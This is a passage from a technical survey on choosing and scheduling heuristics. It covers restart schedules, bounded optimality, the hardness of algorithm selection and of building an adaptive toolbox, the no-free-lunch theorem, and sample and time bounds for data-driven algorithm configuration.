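Each time the schedule completes two runs of the same length, it adds one run twice as long. The first 31 runs consist of sixteen runs of 1 step, eight of 2, four of 4, two of 8 and one of 16. The agent has then spent 16 steps on each of five lengths, or 80 steps in all. Whichever length is best, the schedule includes one that is at least as long but less than twice as long, and it spends as much time on that length as on any other.

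In the example, runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps cannot succeed, and the agent spends 64 steps on them before its first run that could. If that run fails, more short runs follow. The agent takes about 660 steps on average, compared with 100 for an agent that knows when to stop.

*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to robot motion planning, states the general result. If the best possible strategy for a heuristic takes ℓ steps on average, the schedule takes O(ℓ log ℓ), and no schedule that works for every heuristic can have a better worst-case bound. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives a simple estimate of ℓ that is correct to within a constant factor. The estimate is the smallest value of t/q over all probabilities q, where t is the number of steps within which a single run finishes with probability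 q. Here it is 10 / 0.1 = 100.

A set of eleven heuristics shows why some logarithmic loss is unavoidable. The first finishes in 1 step with probability 1/1024, the second in 2 steps with probability 2/1024, the third in 4 steps with probability 4/1024, and so on, up to one that always finishes in 1,024 steps. A run that doesn't finish at its heuristic's given step never finishes. An agent that knows which heuristic it has needs 1,024 steps on average, whichever one it is.

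An agent that doesn't know which run length is best must prepare for all eleven. To have a good chance with each, it needs about one run of 1,024 steps, two of at least 512, four of at least 256, and so on down to 1,024 runs of at least one step. A long run also counts as a short one, so the shortest schedule has one run of 1,024 steps, one of 512, two of 256, four of 128, and so on down to 512 runs of one step. The total is 1,024 + 10 × 512 = 6,144 steps, six times the 1,024 needed for any one length. Every doubling of ℓ adds another length to prepare for, so the ratio grows with log ℓ.

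Restarting a heuristic helps only if its failures come from bad luck in its random choices. If it always fails on the same tenth of instances, restarting won't help, and the agent needs a different heuristic for those instances.

### Acting before an unknown deadline

An agent may also have to act before it has a good answer. For example, a chess program loses if it finds the right move only after its clock has run out. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that artificial intelligence researchers had been using the wrong standard for such cases. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which is impossible if choosing takes time. Another standard requires only that the agent eventually work out what the best action would have been, which a chess program can do while still taking 10^50 times too long.

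Choosing the best amount of thought for each decision can take longer than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine does better, on average, in the environments it is designed for. A given machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be bounded-optimal, although finding it may be very hard.

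They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which resembles the constant factors of complexity theory. Let V*(A, M, n) be the worst result that program A gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program A is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program B and every n > n₀,

V*(A, kM, n) ≥ V*(B, M, n),

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing A more time because the deadline doesn't move. If a letter on a conveyor belt reaches the sorting gate after three seconds, a program that needs six is no use.

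If the agent doesn't know the deadline, it can use a doubling construction. It runs a good program for a deadline of 1 second, then one for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the latest result. On a machine four times as fast, the agent's result is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the true deadline. Suppose the deadline comes after 5 seconds. The programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds need at most 15 seconds on the original machine, or 3.75 on the fast one, so the agent already has the result of a program designed for 8 seconds.

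Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. One optimal plan is to run the first rule and then the second, which gives an average quality of 0.25. The doubling construction has no rule to run in the first second, then runs the first rule twice and the third once.

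| Plan | Machine | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| First rule, then second | original | 0.25 |
| Doubling construction | original | 0.16 |
| Doubling construction | four times as fast | 0.55 |
| Best plan for this deadline distribution | four times as fast | 0.58 |

On the original machine, the doubling construction loses about a third of the average quality, because the third rule finishes after 11 seconds, when every deadline has passed. On the faster machine, it comes close to the best plan because it has time to run all the rules in the sequence.

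The general theorem needs more than a fourfold speed-up if the component programs are only asymptotically optimal. If the program for the jth deadline needs a machine k_j times as fast, the whole construction needs a speed-up of four times the largest k_j, so the guarantee fails if these factors grow without limit. The construction also assumes that a good program is already available for each deadline.

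The agent must also know when to stop. It can act when a signal announces the deadline. If instead its answer loses value with every second of delay, it needs to know what quality of answer is worth waiting for. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, Herbert Simon's term for the standard at which a satisficing agent stops searching.

### When nobody can check a "no"

Universal search works for satisfiability because anyone can check a satisfying assignment. But an agent may need to know that a formula has no satisfying assignment, for example to be sure that a circuit never gives a wrong result. It can't rotate among all programs and accept the first "no", because that answer could come from a program that outputs "no" for every formula.

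The agent could demand a proof with each "no". A proof system for unsatisfiable formulas is a fast method of checking proofs that accepts at least one proof for every unsatisfiable formula and none for any satisfiable one. Universal search can then look for proofs just as it looks for assignments. The choice of system affects how long the proofs must be. Haken's formulas about pigeons and holes need exponentially long refutations by resolution, but Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that they have proofs of polynomial length in a stronger system.

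An ideal proof system would have, for every other proof system, a fast program that translates that system's proofs into its own. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed in 1989 that such a system exists if and only if there is an optimal method for certifying "no", meaning a method that is always right and, on every unsatisfiable formula, takes at most polynomially longer than any other correct method. The argument that an ideal system yields an optimal method uses universal search to look for proofs in that system. The record of a correct method's run on an unsatisfiable formula is a kind of proof, and a fast program translates it into a proof in the ideal system. One of the programs that universal search tries therefore runs the method and translates the record.

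Nobody knows whether an ideal system exists. Many people conjecture that it doesn't, according to *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009). The obstacle to building an optimal method by rotation is that there is no known efficient way to list all the correct methods without including incorrect ones.

Hirsch and Itsykson proved that an optimal method does exist if the agent accepts a small risk of error. They replace the requirement that a program be correct with a test of how often it is wrong. The agent needs a fast way to generate satisfiable formulas at random. It could, for example, choose an assignment first and then pick random clauses that the assignment satisfies. It then does the following:

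1. Run several programs on the formula in rotation. Their number grows slowly with the formula's length, so that every program eventually gets a turn.
2. When one of them claims after T steps that the formula is unsatisfiable, generate many satisfiable formulas and run the same program on each of them repeatedly, for T steps at a time.
3. If the program makes the same claim about these formulas too often, ignore it and let the others continue. Otherwise, accept its answer.

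The agent also chooses a number d that limits the errors. Satisfiable formulas on which the whole procedure has more than a 25% chance of a false "no" make up less than 1/d of those generated. Running several copies and waiting for a fixed fraction to agree reduces the 25%. With 480 copies and a fraction of three-eighths, the bound falls below one in 20,000. In return for these errors, the procedure is at most polynomially slower than any other procedure of the same kind, although the other procedure may have to meet a stricter limit on errors.

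The polynomial bound still allows a great deal of computation. With the constants in Hirsch and Itsykson's proof, testing a single program takes about 6 × 10^16 trial runs when d = 100 and only four programs are in the rotation. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but it would still have to generate test formulas that resemble the ones it will be used on. If the test used randomly generated formulas, a program could pass by being right about almost all of them and still make false claims about formulas that come from circuits. The agent would then accept its claim that a faulty circuit has no faults.

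## Can an agent pick the right heuristic for each problem?

An agent that rotates among ten methods can take ten times as long as the quickest of them would take alone. It could avoid most of this cost by looking at each instance first and running only the method that suits it. This choice is the selector's task, which the computer scientist John Rice described in 1976 as the algorithm selection problem. It has four ingredients:

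- a collection of instances, such as all the formulas a chip designer might want to test
- features, which are facts about an instance that the selector can compute quickly, such as the number of variables in a formula
- a set of heuristics
- a measure of performance, such as running time or the share of right answers

If f(x) stands for the features of an instance x, and p(h, x) for the performance of heuristic h on x, the task is to find a selection rule S that makes p(S(f(x)), x) as high as possible. S picks the same heuristic for any two instances with the same features, so it cannot be perfect if those instances need different heuristics. More detailed features reduce this problem but take longer to compute.

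Imperfect selectors can still be very useful. Lin Xu and colleagues built SATzilla, a program that measures features of a formula, predicts how long each of several satisfiability solvers would take on it, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla won several categories of the 2007 international competition for satisfiability solvers.

### Why perfect selection means solving the problem

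For any yes-or-no problem, an agent can be given two heuristics, one that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no". Exactly one of them is right on each instance, so picking the right heuristic is equivalent to solving the problem. A polynomial-time selector for this pair can therefore be perfect only if the problem is in P. Similarly, a selector that picks correctly on 90% of instances answers 90% of them correctly.

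The same difficulty arises with better heuristics than these two. Suppose two rules for diagnosing chest pain agree on 95% of patients. The selector matters only for the other 5%, and if one of the rules is right about such a patient, picking that rule amounts to making the diagnosis.

An agent can run all its heuristics if they are fast and it can check their answers, but this doesn't work for slow methods. Suppose a formula has a satisfying assignment, and A is one of its variables. One method searches every assignment where A is true, and another searches every assignment where A is false. A selector that always picks a successful search reveals a value of A that works. The agent can fix one variable at a time this way, as in the argument about rough probabilities, and reach a satisfying assignment without running any of the searches. If such a selector were fast, P would equal NP.

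### The adaptive toolbox

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a good selector. In 1999 Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd proposed that the mind contains an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, which evolution and learning have fitted to the situations people face. One of them, Take The Best, can judge which of two cities is larger. It goes through an ordered list of facts, such as whether a city has a train station or a soccer team, and bases its answer on the first one that is true of only one city. In computer simulations, it predicted new data about as well as multiple linear regression, or better.

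The theory also needs a selector to choose among heuristics, and critics have complained that its supporters never specified one. *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015) gives a formal model. A situation is a list of facts, each true or false, and some actions are satisfactory in it. A heuristic is an ordered list of questions about single facts, each with an action attached. The agent takes the action attached to the first question whose answer is "yes", or a default action if there is none. The selector has the same form, except that each question has a heuristic attached instead of an action. Such a toolbox is fast to use, with a bound of about 20,000 steps for 100 facts.

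Building a good toolbox is much harder. Given an environment, a size limit and a required success rate, the problem is to decide whether any toolbox within the limit achieves that rate. Sweers proved that this is NP-hard, by a reduction from a problem about networks that we can describe in terms of fire stations. A county wants to build at most k stations so that every town either has one or borders a town that does. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. The reduction turns the county into an environment:

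1. Each town becomes a situation and also an action. The action for a town is satisfactory in that town's situation and in those of its neighbours. The facts in each situation show which towns are nearby.
2. For each town there is also a dummy situation, with one satisfactory action that is useless anywhere else.
3. The toolbox may contain one heuristic with at most k actions, and it must succeed in half of all situations.

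If k stations are enough, the k matching actions succeed in every town's situation, and these make up half of all situations. Conversely, suppose some toolbox succeeds in half of the situations, and m of those are dummies. At least m of its actions are used on the dummies, so at most k − m actions cover all but m of the towns. Adding a station in each of the m uncovered towns gives a plan with at most k stations.

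Lowering the required success rate doesn't help. With nine dummies per town instead of one, the toolbox has to succeed in only 10% of situations, and the same argument works.

Gradual improvement doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Suppose a toolbox works perfectly until one new situation appears. Sweers proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the toolbox can be changed to work perfectly again within the same size limit. In the proof, one question near the end of the heuristic handles every situation that the earlier questions miss. The new situation means that this question must lead to a different action. The earlier questions then have to cover all the old situations without it, and choosing them is the fire-station problem again.

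Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, similarly argue that no process of adaptation, whether natural selection, learning or a mixture, can guarantee even a minimally successful toolbox without astronomical resources. Their formal model is based on one from *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017). Letting the toolbox evolve together with its environment doesn't remove the problem. They conclude that the theory doesn't yet explain how people could have acquired such a toolbox, not that people lack one.

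### When a good toolbox is easier to build

Sweers found that adaptation becomes tractable if the environment meets two conditions. It must have few facts, or few groups of facts that always agree with each other. It must also have few useful actions, or few that are satisfactory in any one situation. The required time may still grow very quickly with these two numbers, but it grows only polynomially with everything else. Restricting the size of the toolbox or the success rate is not enough to make adaptation tractable.

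It is unclear whether real environments are this simple. Sweers notes that the front page of a newspaper alone contains more than a hundred facts. Many facts overlap, but her result requires them to agree perfectly. Her method also tries every possible toolbox, so it is feasible only with very few facts and actions. Five facts and five actions already allow up to 78 billion different heuristics, before any are combined into a toolbox.

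Supporters of the toolbox have proposed several explanations of how people select a heuristic. Gigerenzer suggests that people have many simple selection mechanisms instead of a single general one, and that often only a few heuristics apply. For example, the recognition heuristic, which favours an option you recognise over one you don't, can't be used if you recognise both. Todd and others have suggested that the selector may itself be a heuristic, while Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn from feedback which heuristic to use. Supporters also stress that decisions need only be good enough, not optimal.

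Arguing that decisions only need to be good enough doesn't get around the theorem, which already applies to a success rate of 10%. The argument that few heuristics apply to each problem is more helpful, because it makes selection easier, but something must still have produced a set in which those few are good.

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) finds that two rival theories also leave evolution with an intractable design problem. One, which Lieder and Griffiths (2019) defend in *Resource-rational analysis*, holds that people make optimal use of limited computing resources. The other holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. By contrast, the classical agent that maximises expected utility is tractable to evolve but intractable to run.

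These theorems are about worst cases, and the fire-station proof also depends on a strict size limit. In the environments it constructs, a learner could repeatedly add the action that is satisfactory in the most town situations not yet covered. By a standard result about greedy methods, this covers all n towns with at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of actions, or about eight times as many for 1,000 towns. A learner allowed a larger toolbox can therefore handle these environments. Ordering the facts in Take The Best is harder. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon showed in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find an order close to the best one.

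People also don't need a toolbox that works in every conceivable environment. The theorems allow human heuristics to work well, but only if human environments have special features, and nobody has yet shown that those features are enough.

### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a heuristic also takes time, so an agent might have to decide how long to spend on it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could first choose a method for deciding, and before that a method for choosing the method, and so on, in the endless regress that worried Savage.

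In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013, first presented in 1988), Hansson and Mayer argued that no agent can guarantee the best solution once the time and effort of finding it count. They imagine a general who must choose between two colonels. One would take three days to produce a brilliant and safe plan, while the other could produce a riskier one in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would choose the safe one, but he may not have three days.

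Their argument covers even an agent with unlimited resources, as long as it prefers to use fewer of them. Suppose the agent is searching for a short route through a maze. It must examine every step of the route it reports. To know that no other turn leads to a shorter route, it must also examine steps that are not on that route. But a search that went straight to the same route would have used fewer resources, so an agent that checks whether its solution is the best has not found the best one.

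This rules out a guarantee, but an agent might still find the best solution by luck. The argument also compares the agent with a search that happens to go in the right direction on that instance. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by judging programs by their average performance.

An agent can avoid the regress through metareasoning, which means estimating the value of further thought. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) divides the value of a computation into its benefit to the decision and the losses from carrying it out, including those from delay. Suppose the right medical treatment is worth 100 points and 4 points are lost for every minute of delay. A doctor expects to choose correctly with probability 70% at once, 80% after one minute of analysis, 85% after two and 87% after three. The net values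 are 70, 76, 77 and 75, so the doctor should stop after two minutes. If 12 points were lost per minute, the doctor should act at once. As Horvitz argued, a rough heuristic can then be better than a full analysis, even for someone who accepts probability theory as the ideal.

Such estimates are themselves heuristics. A common shortcut considers one computation at a time, which can make an agent stop too early. Suppose an agent consults advisers who are each independently right 70% of the time, and follows the majority. After hearing one adviser, it gains nothing by hearing just one more, because the second can only agree or produce a tie. Hearing two more would raise its accuracy to 78.4%, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would miss this gain.

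The regress ends because a designer or earlier learning has already fixed the agent's estimation rule, so the agent doesn't choose one each time. Some theorists instead treat the infinite series of decisions as having a limit and look for the best option there, but Thorstad doubts that real agents face any such problem. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing, or accepting whatever is good enough. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a good enough result, and that satisficing requires further choices, such as how high to set the standard.

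His own answer is to judge each level separately. An agent can be rational to use a quick method even when the action it chooses that way is irrational. In the well-known puzzle he uses as an example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their answer and the reasoning behind it are wrong, but their selector may be sound, because one that overrode every quick answer would waste a lot of time. At higher levels, the best decision may be not to deliberate at all.

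### How many methods are worth keeping?

If choosing among methods takes time, an agent may do better with fewer of them. In an example with invented numbers, an agent faces three kinds of yes-or-no question equally often, and a right answer is worth 2, 20 or 200 seconds of its time, depending on the kind. The agent can guess immediately and be right half the time, use a quick method that takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, or use a careful method that takes 15 seconds and is right 95% of the time. It picks the best available method for each kind of question, and each method beyond the first adds a fixed delay to every choice. The table gives the average value per question, in seconds.

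| Methods kept | No delay | 0.1 seconds per extra method | 1 second | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Quick and careful | 62.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 52.8 |
| All three | 63.0 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 43.0 |

The second method adds 7.5 seconds of value and the third adds only 0.2. An agent should therefore keep all three if choosing among them takes almost no time, two if it takes a second, and one if it takes ten seconds.

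Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths studied this trade-off in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual-Process Theories* (2021). Many psychologists believe that people have a fast, error-prone system and a slow, more accurate one. Milli and colleagues asked why there should be exactly two. They simulated agents in four settings, including choosing between two options and planning a series of moves. In the two-option setting, each system runs a fixed number of mental simulations, and the agent takes the option that most of them favour.

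The best number of systems rose as the agent's problems became more varied, and fell as choosing among systems took more effort. Two systems were best over a plausible range of conditions, and the best pair was one that hardly deliberates and one that deliberates for longer. This shows that having two systems could be efficient, but the result depends on an assumption about how much effort choosing takes, which nobody has measured directly in people.

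### How people learn to choose

Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, describes a model of how people might solve Rice's problem. For each problem, the selector picks the heuristic h with the highest value of

E[R | problem, h] − γ × E[T | problem, h],

where R is the reward from the resulting decision, T is the time the heuristic takes, and γ is the value of a unit of time. The selector doesn't compute these expectations exactly. It predicts them from a weighted sum of the problem's features and adjusts the weights after seeing how each heuristic performs, so every choice takes only a quick calculation.

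An experiment by Rieskamp and Otto gives some evidence for this kind of learning. Participants repeatedly judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using several facts about each, and were told after each judgement whether they were right. For one group, the companies were chosen so that Take The Best worked well. For the other, methods that combined all the facts did better. The first group came to use Take The Best more often than the second. Lieder reports that his model reproduces this pattern. In three further experiments, people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, those who began by thinking too much learned to think less, and people learned to adapt their choice of strategy.

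What people learn is not optimal, however. In a set of gambling tasks, Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for heuristics that best balanced winnings against effort. One was a version of Take The Best in which a person checks only each gamble's payoff for the most likely outcome and accepts the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. People often used this heuristic in the environments it suited. But overall, Lieder estimates that people's decisions were at most 88% as good as they could have been, after accounting for the effort of thinking.

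### No free lunch

Learning which heuristic to use only works if past problems carry some information about future ones. David Wolpert and William Macready made this precise in 1997 with their "no free lunch" theorem. Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of values. A search method visits a point, sees its value, chooses another point on the basis of what it has seen, and never visits the same point twice. Then for any two search methods a and b, any number of visits m, and any sequence d of m values,

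Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum covers every function f from X to Y. In other words, if all functions are equally likely, every method sees each sequence of values with the same probability. Any measure of performance that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for all methods.

For example, if each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. One method opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the right-hand box first and uses what it finds to decide which to open next. Both methods find their first coin after opening one box in four of the arrangements, two boxes in two, and three boxes in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins.

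The proof uses the fact that if all functions are equally likely, every value is equally likely at the next unvisited point, regardless of the values already seen. A selector that switches between methods based on their results so far is itself a search method, so the theorem applies to it too.

This limit comes from a lack of information, not of computing power. The theorem counts visits and ignores computing time, so it also applies to an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent still couldn't work out whether an unopened box contains a coin. By contrast, the selector that picks between "always yes" and "always no" lacks only computing power. A formula's text determines whether the formula is satisfiable, so with unlimited computing power the selector would always be right.

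The theorem's average also gives most of its weight to functions that no agent is likely to meet. For example, a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each 20-bit string has about a million values, so listing them takes about a million bits. Most million-bit strings can't be described much more briefly, so almost all of these functions look like noise.

In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if rearranging any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. Temperatures on a map don't meet this condition, because nearby places usually have similar temperatures and shuffling the readings would destroy that pattern. Someone looking for the warmest place can therefore do better than average by searching near the warm places they have already found.

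## What can be guaranteed by learning from experience which heuristics work?

An agent often can't describe what its problems have in common, but it may have a record of past ones. The simplest useful assumption is that past and future problems are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can then try its heuristics on the past problems and keep the one that does best.

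### How many past instances are enough?

If an agent tests many heuristics on only a few instances, a mediocre one may perform best by chance. In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) used statistical learning theory to work out how many instances are needed to prevent this.

For a finite set of heuristics, the calculation is short. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the agent tests N heuristics on m instances. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the chance that one heuristic's average on the sample differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). The chance that this happens to any of the N heuristics is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, the agent needs

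m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With 1,000 heuristics, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the agent needs 2,442 instances. Its choice is then within 0.1 of the best, because the chosen heuristic may look up to 0.05 better than it is and the best one up to 0.05 worse. With a million heuristics, the agent needs only 3,823 instances.

Many heuristics have an adjustable number in them, which makes the set infinite and this formula useless. One of Gupta and Roughgarden's examples is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items that fits. A greedy rule scores an item of value v and size s as v/s^ρ, then goes through the items from the highest score to the lowest and packs each one that still fits. With ρ = 0 it looks only at value, and with ρ = 1 it looks at value per unit of size. Two knapsacks of capacity 10 show why the choice of ρ matters:

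- One has items of value 10 and size 9, value 6 and size 5, and value 5 and size 5. If ρ is below about 0.87, the rule packs the large item and has no room for another, for a total of 10. If ρ is higher, it packs the two smaller items, for a total of 11.
- The other has an item of value 10 and size 10 and an item of value 2 and size 1. If ρ is below about 0.70, the rule packs the large item. If ρ is higher, it packs the small item, and the large one no longer fits.

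No value of ρ is best for both knapsacks. The best compromise depends on how often the source produces each kind, which the agent can estimate from the sample.

On a given sample, the infinitely many values of ρ produce only finitely many different results. As ρ rises, two items of different sizes swap places in the ranking at most once. An instance with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so the swaps in m such instances divide the range of ρ into at most 4,950m + 1 intervals. All the rules within an interval pack the same items, so the agent can find the best rule for the sample by testing one value from each interval. Testing evenly spaced values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2 may miss the best rule, because its interval may lie between two of them.

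The same count limits how easily luck can mislead the agent. The measure that Gupta and Roughgarden use is the pseudo-dimension of a family of heuristics. It is the largest number d for which there are d instances, each with a threshold, such that every one of the 2^d patterns of results above and below the thresholds comes from some heuristic in the family. For knapsacks of 100 items, d instances allow at most 4,950d + 1 patterns. At d = 17 this is 84,151, which is less than 2^17 = 131,072, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 16. In general it grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. A sample is large enough if

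m ≥ c × (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ)),

where losses lie between 0 and H, and c is a constant.

The US Federal Communications Commission used a greedy rule of this type in its 2016 auction to buy back broadcasting licences. The designers chose a version by trial and error on synthetic instances. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theorem justifies this approach in hindsight, since trial and error is reliable for such simple families of rules. This justification holds only if the synthetic instances resembled the real ones.

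The theorem also applies to a selector that looks at features. If the selector sorts instances into k classes and learns a heuristic for each, the pseudo-dimension can be up to k times as large. Finer classes let the selector match heuristics to instances more closely, but it needs more past instances to learn from.

Even the best heuristic in a family may be poor, but sorting has a family that avoids this problem. In 2006 Nir Ailon and colleagues designed a method that learns from past lists how to divide new ones into buckets before sorting each bucket. If the entries of a list are independent, the learned method takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest possible method for lists from the same source. Few other problems have a family of heuristics with such a guarantee.

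Later work has extended these bounds to other families. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) addresses the harder case of tuning several parameters of a method that itself fits a model to data. It reports closing the gap between the number of instances known to be enough and the number known to be necessary. All such results need a record of instances similar to future ones. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes this requirement as the tradeoff for avoiding explicit assumptions about what the instances are like.

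### When the loss is running time

The sample bound grows with the square of H, the largest possible loss, and H can be very large when the loss is running time. Suppose a solver takes 100 million seconds (about three years) on one in a million instances and 1 second on the rest. Its average is 101 seconds. An agent that tests it on 10,000 instances has a 99% chance of seeing only one-second runs, in which case it will prefer this solver to one that always takes 2 seconds. If the agent draws a bad instance, it has to wait about three years for the result.

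The agent therefore has to cut long runs off, and it can't promise anything about the average time of runs it never finishes. Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017), in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, introduced a weaker standard. A heuristic is (ε, δ)-optimal if there is some cut-off time that it exceeds on at most a share δ of instances, and its average time with runs stopped at the cut-off is at most 1 + ε times the best heuristic's full average. They illustrate the definition with three heuristics and 1,000 equally likely instances:

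| Heuristic | Times in milliseconds | Full average | Cut-off | Average with cut-off | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 on all | 10 | none | 10 | 0% |
| C2 | 11 on 990, 1,000 on 10 | 20.9 | 11 | 11 | 1% |
| C3 | 5 on 800, 100 on 100, 1,000 on 100 | 114 | 100 | 24 | 10% |
| C3 | same | 114 | 5 | 5 | 20% |

C1 is the best heuristic, and C2 is within 10% of it if the agent disregards the slowest 1% of instances. If the agent disregards the slowest 20%, C3 counts as optimal too, although its average over all instances is more than eleven times that of C1. A guarantee with a large δ therefore suits only an agent that can accept abandoning a fraction δ of its instances.

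Their method, Structured Procrastination, finds such a heuristic as follows:

1. Give each heuristic a queue of random instances, each with a very short time limit.
2. Choose the heuristic with the lowest average recorded time, counting an unfinished run as if it had ended at its limit.
3. Run that heuristic on the next instance in its queue. If it doesn't finish, double the limit for that instance and move it to the back of the queue.
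4. Repeat until the time for tuning runs out, then return the heuristic with the largest total recorded time.

Step 4 returns the heuristic with the largest total because the procedure switches away from a heuristic as soon as its average rises above another's, so the one with the largest total is the one that kept looking fast. If Step 4 returned the heuristic with the lowest average instead, a few unusual runs just before the end could change the result. The name comes from an essay by the philosopher John Perry, who recommended putting off daunting tasks by doing easier ones.

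Most earlier methods run some heuristic to completion before they can set a shorter time limit for the others. If one of ten heuristics takes a second and the other nine take a day each, the first run has a 90% chance of taking a day. Structured Procrastination tries all ten briefly and finds the quick one long before a day has passed.

If the heuristic that is fastest on average, out of n, takes an average time of OPT, Structured Procrastination needs about n × OPT / (ε²δ) of computing time, up to a logarithmic factor. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from that factor. With 1,000 heuristics, a best average of 10 seconds and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one processor, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

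Most real cases are easier, because many heuristics are so slow that a rough measurement is enough to reject them. *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) starts with a guess at the best average running time, gives every heuristic a matching total time limit for a batch of instances, and rejects those that exceed it. If they all exceed it, the method doubles the guess. It finishes sooner when a heuristic's running times vary little, but the user has to fix ε and δ in advance.

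Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues (2019), in *Procrastinating with Confidence*, removed that requirement and made the original method faster at rejecting bad heuristics. The new version chooses the heuristic with the lowest cautious estimate of its average time, which lets it start with far fewer instances in each queue. In their example, two heuristics take 100 and 1,000 milliseconds on every instance. The original method runs for over half an hour before it has any evidence of which is faster, while the new one needs less than two minutes.

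They also tested the new method on stored running times for 972 settings of a satisfiability solver, minisat, on 20,118 formulas. It found a setting among the fastest 1% after about 10 days of processor time, while LeapsAndBounds took at least 100 days for every ε and δ they tried. Finding the best setting took about 525 days. If the better setting saves 10 seconds per formula, the agent has to solve 86,400 formulas to recover the 10 days it spent on tuning.

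A solver with dozens of parameters has too many settings to list, so these methods test a random selection. A sample of 300 settings has a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 1%. The guarantee applies only to the settings in the sample.

### Guarantees that cost little in practice

Average running time does not always measure what the agent cares about. If an answer is worthless after an hour, a run of two hours is no worse than a run of two years. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) replaces running time with a utility between 0 and 1 that falls as a run gets longer. A one-in-a-million instance can then change the average utility by at most one millionth, so the agent no longer has to disregard a share of its instances to deal with rare long runs.

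Until recently, engineers who wanted good results still used methods without guarantees. The best known, SMAC, builds a statistical model of which settings work well and uses it to choose what to try next. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) adds a similar model to COUP, a procedure with guarantees. This version still draws every second setting at random, so a misleading model can at most double the number of settings COUP needs to try.

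They compared COUP with SMAC on four satisfiability solvers and 20 sets of formulas, with four days of tuning for each of the 80 combinations. Utility was 1 for runs of up to a millisecond and 0 for runs of an hour or more. In between, it fell by the same amount each time the running time doubled. The two methods' results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases; of the rest, SMAC did better in five and COUP in four. COUP also gives a proven limit on how much worse its choice can be than the best setting it has tried, although for every solver this limit was still loose after four days on at least one set of formulas. They now lean towards recommending methods with guarantees for practical use, but plan to test more utility functions and competing methods first.

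The best heuristic can depend on the utility function. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 international competition for satisfiability solvers, which gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula. Under the competition's scoring rule, the winner would also have won with any limit above about 1,000 seconds. With much shorter limits, the solver that came fourth would have won.

### When the instances can change

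A fixed source of instances is a strong assumption, because chip designers change their designs and an opponent may pick instances to make the agent do badly. Without that assumption, an agent can still have a guarantee on its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single heuristic in hindsight.

Suppose an agent makes T decisions. Before each one it chooses one of N heuristics, and afterwards it learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that each heuristic had or would have had. Always using the heuristic with the lowest total loss so far can work badly. Suppose there are two heuristics, A and B. On the first decision A loses 0.5 and B loses 0. After that they alternate, starting with B, so that one loses 1 and the other loses 0. From the second decision on, the heuristic with the lower total is always the one that loses 1 next. After 10,000 decisions, the agent has lost almost 10,000,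 while either heuristic alone would have lost only about 5,000.

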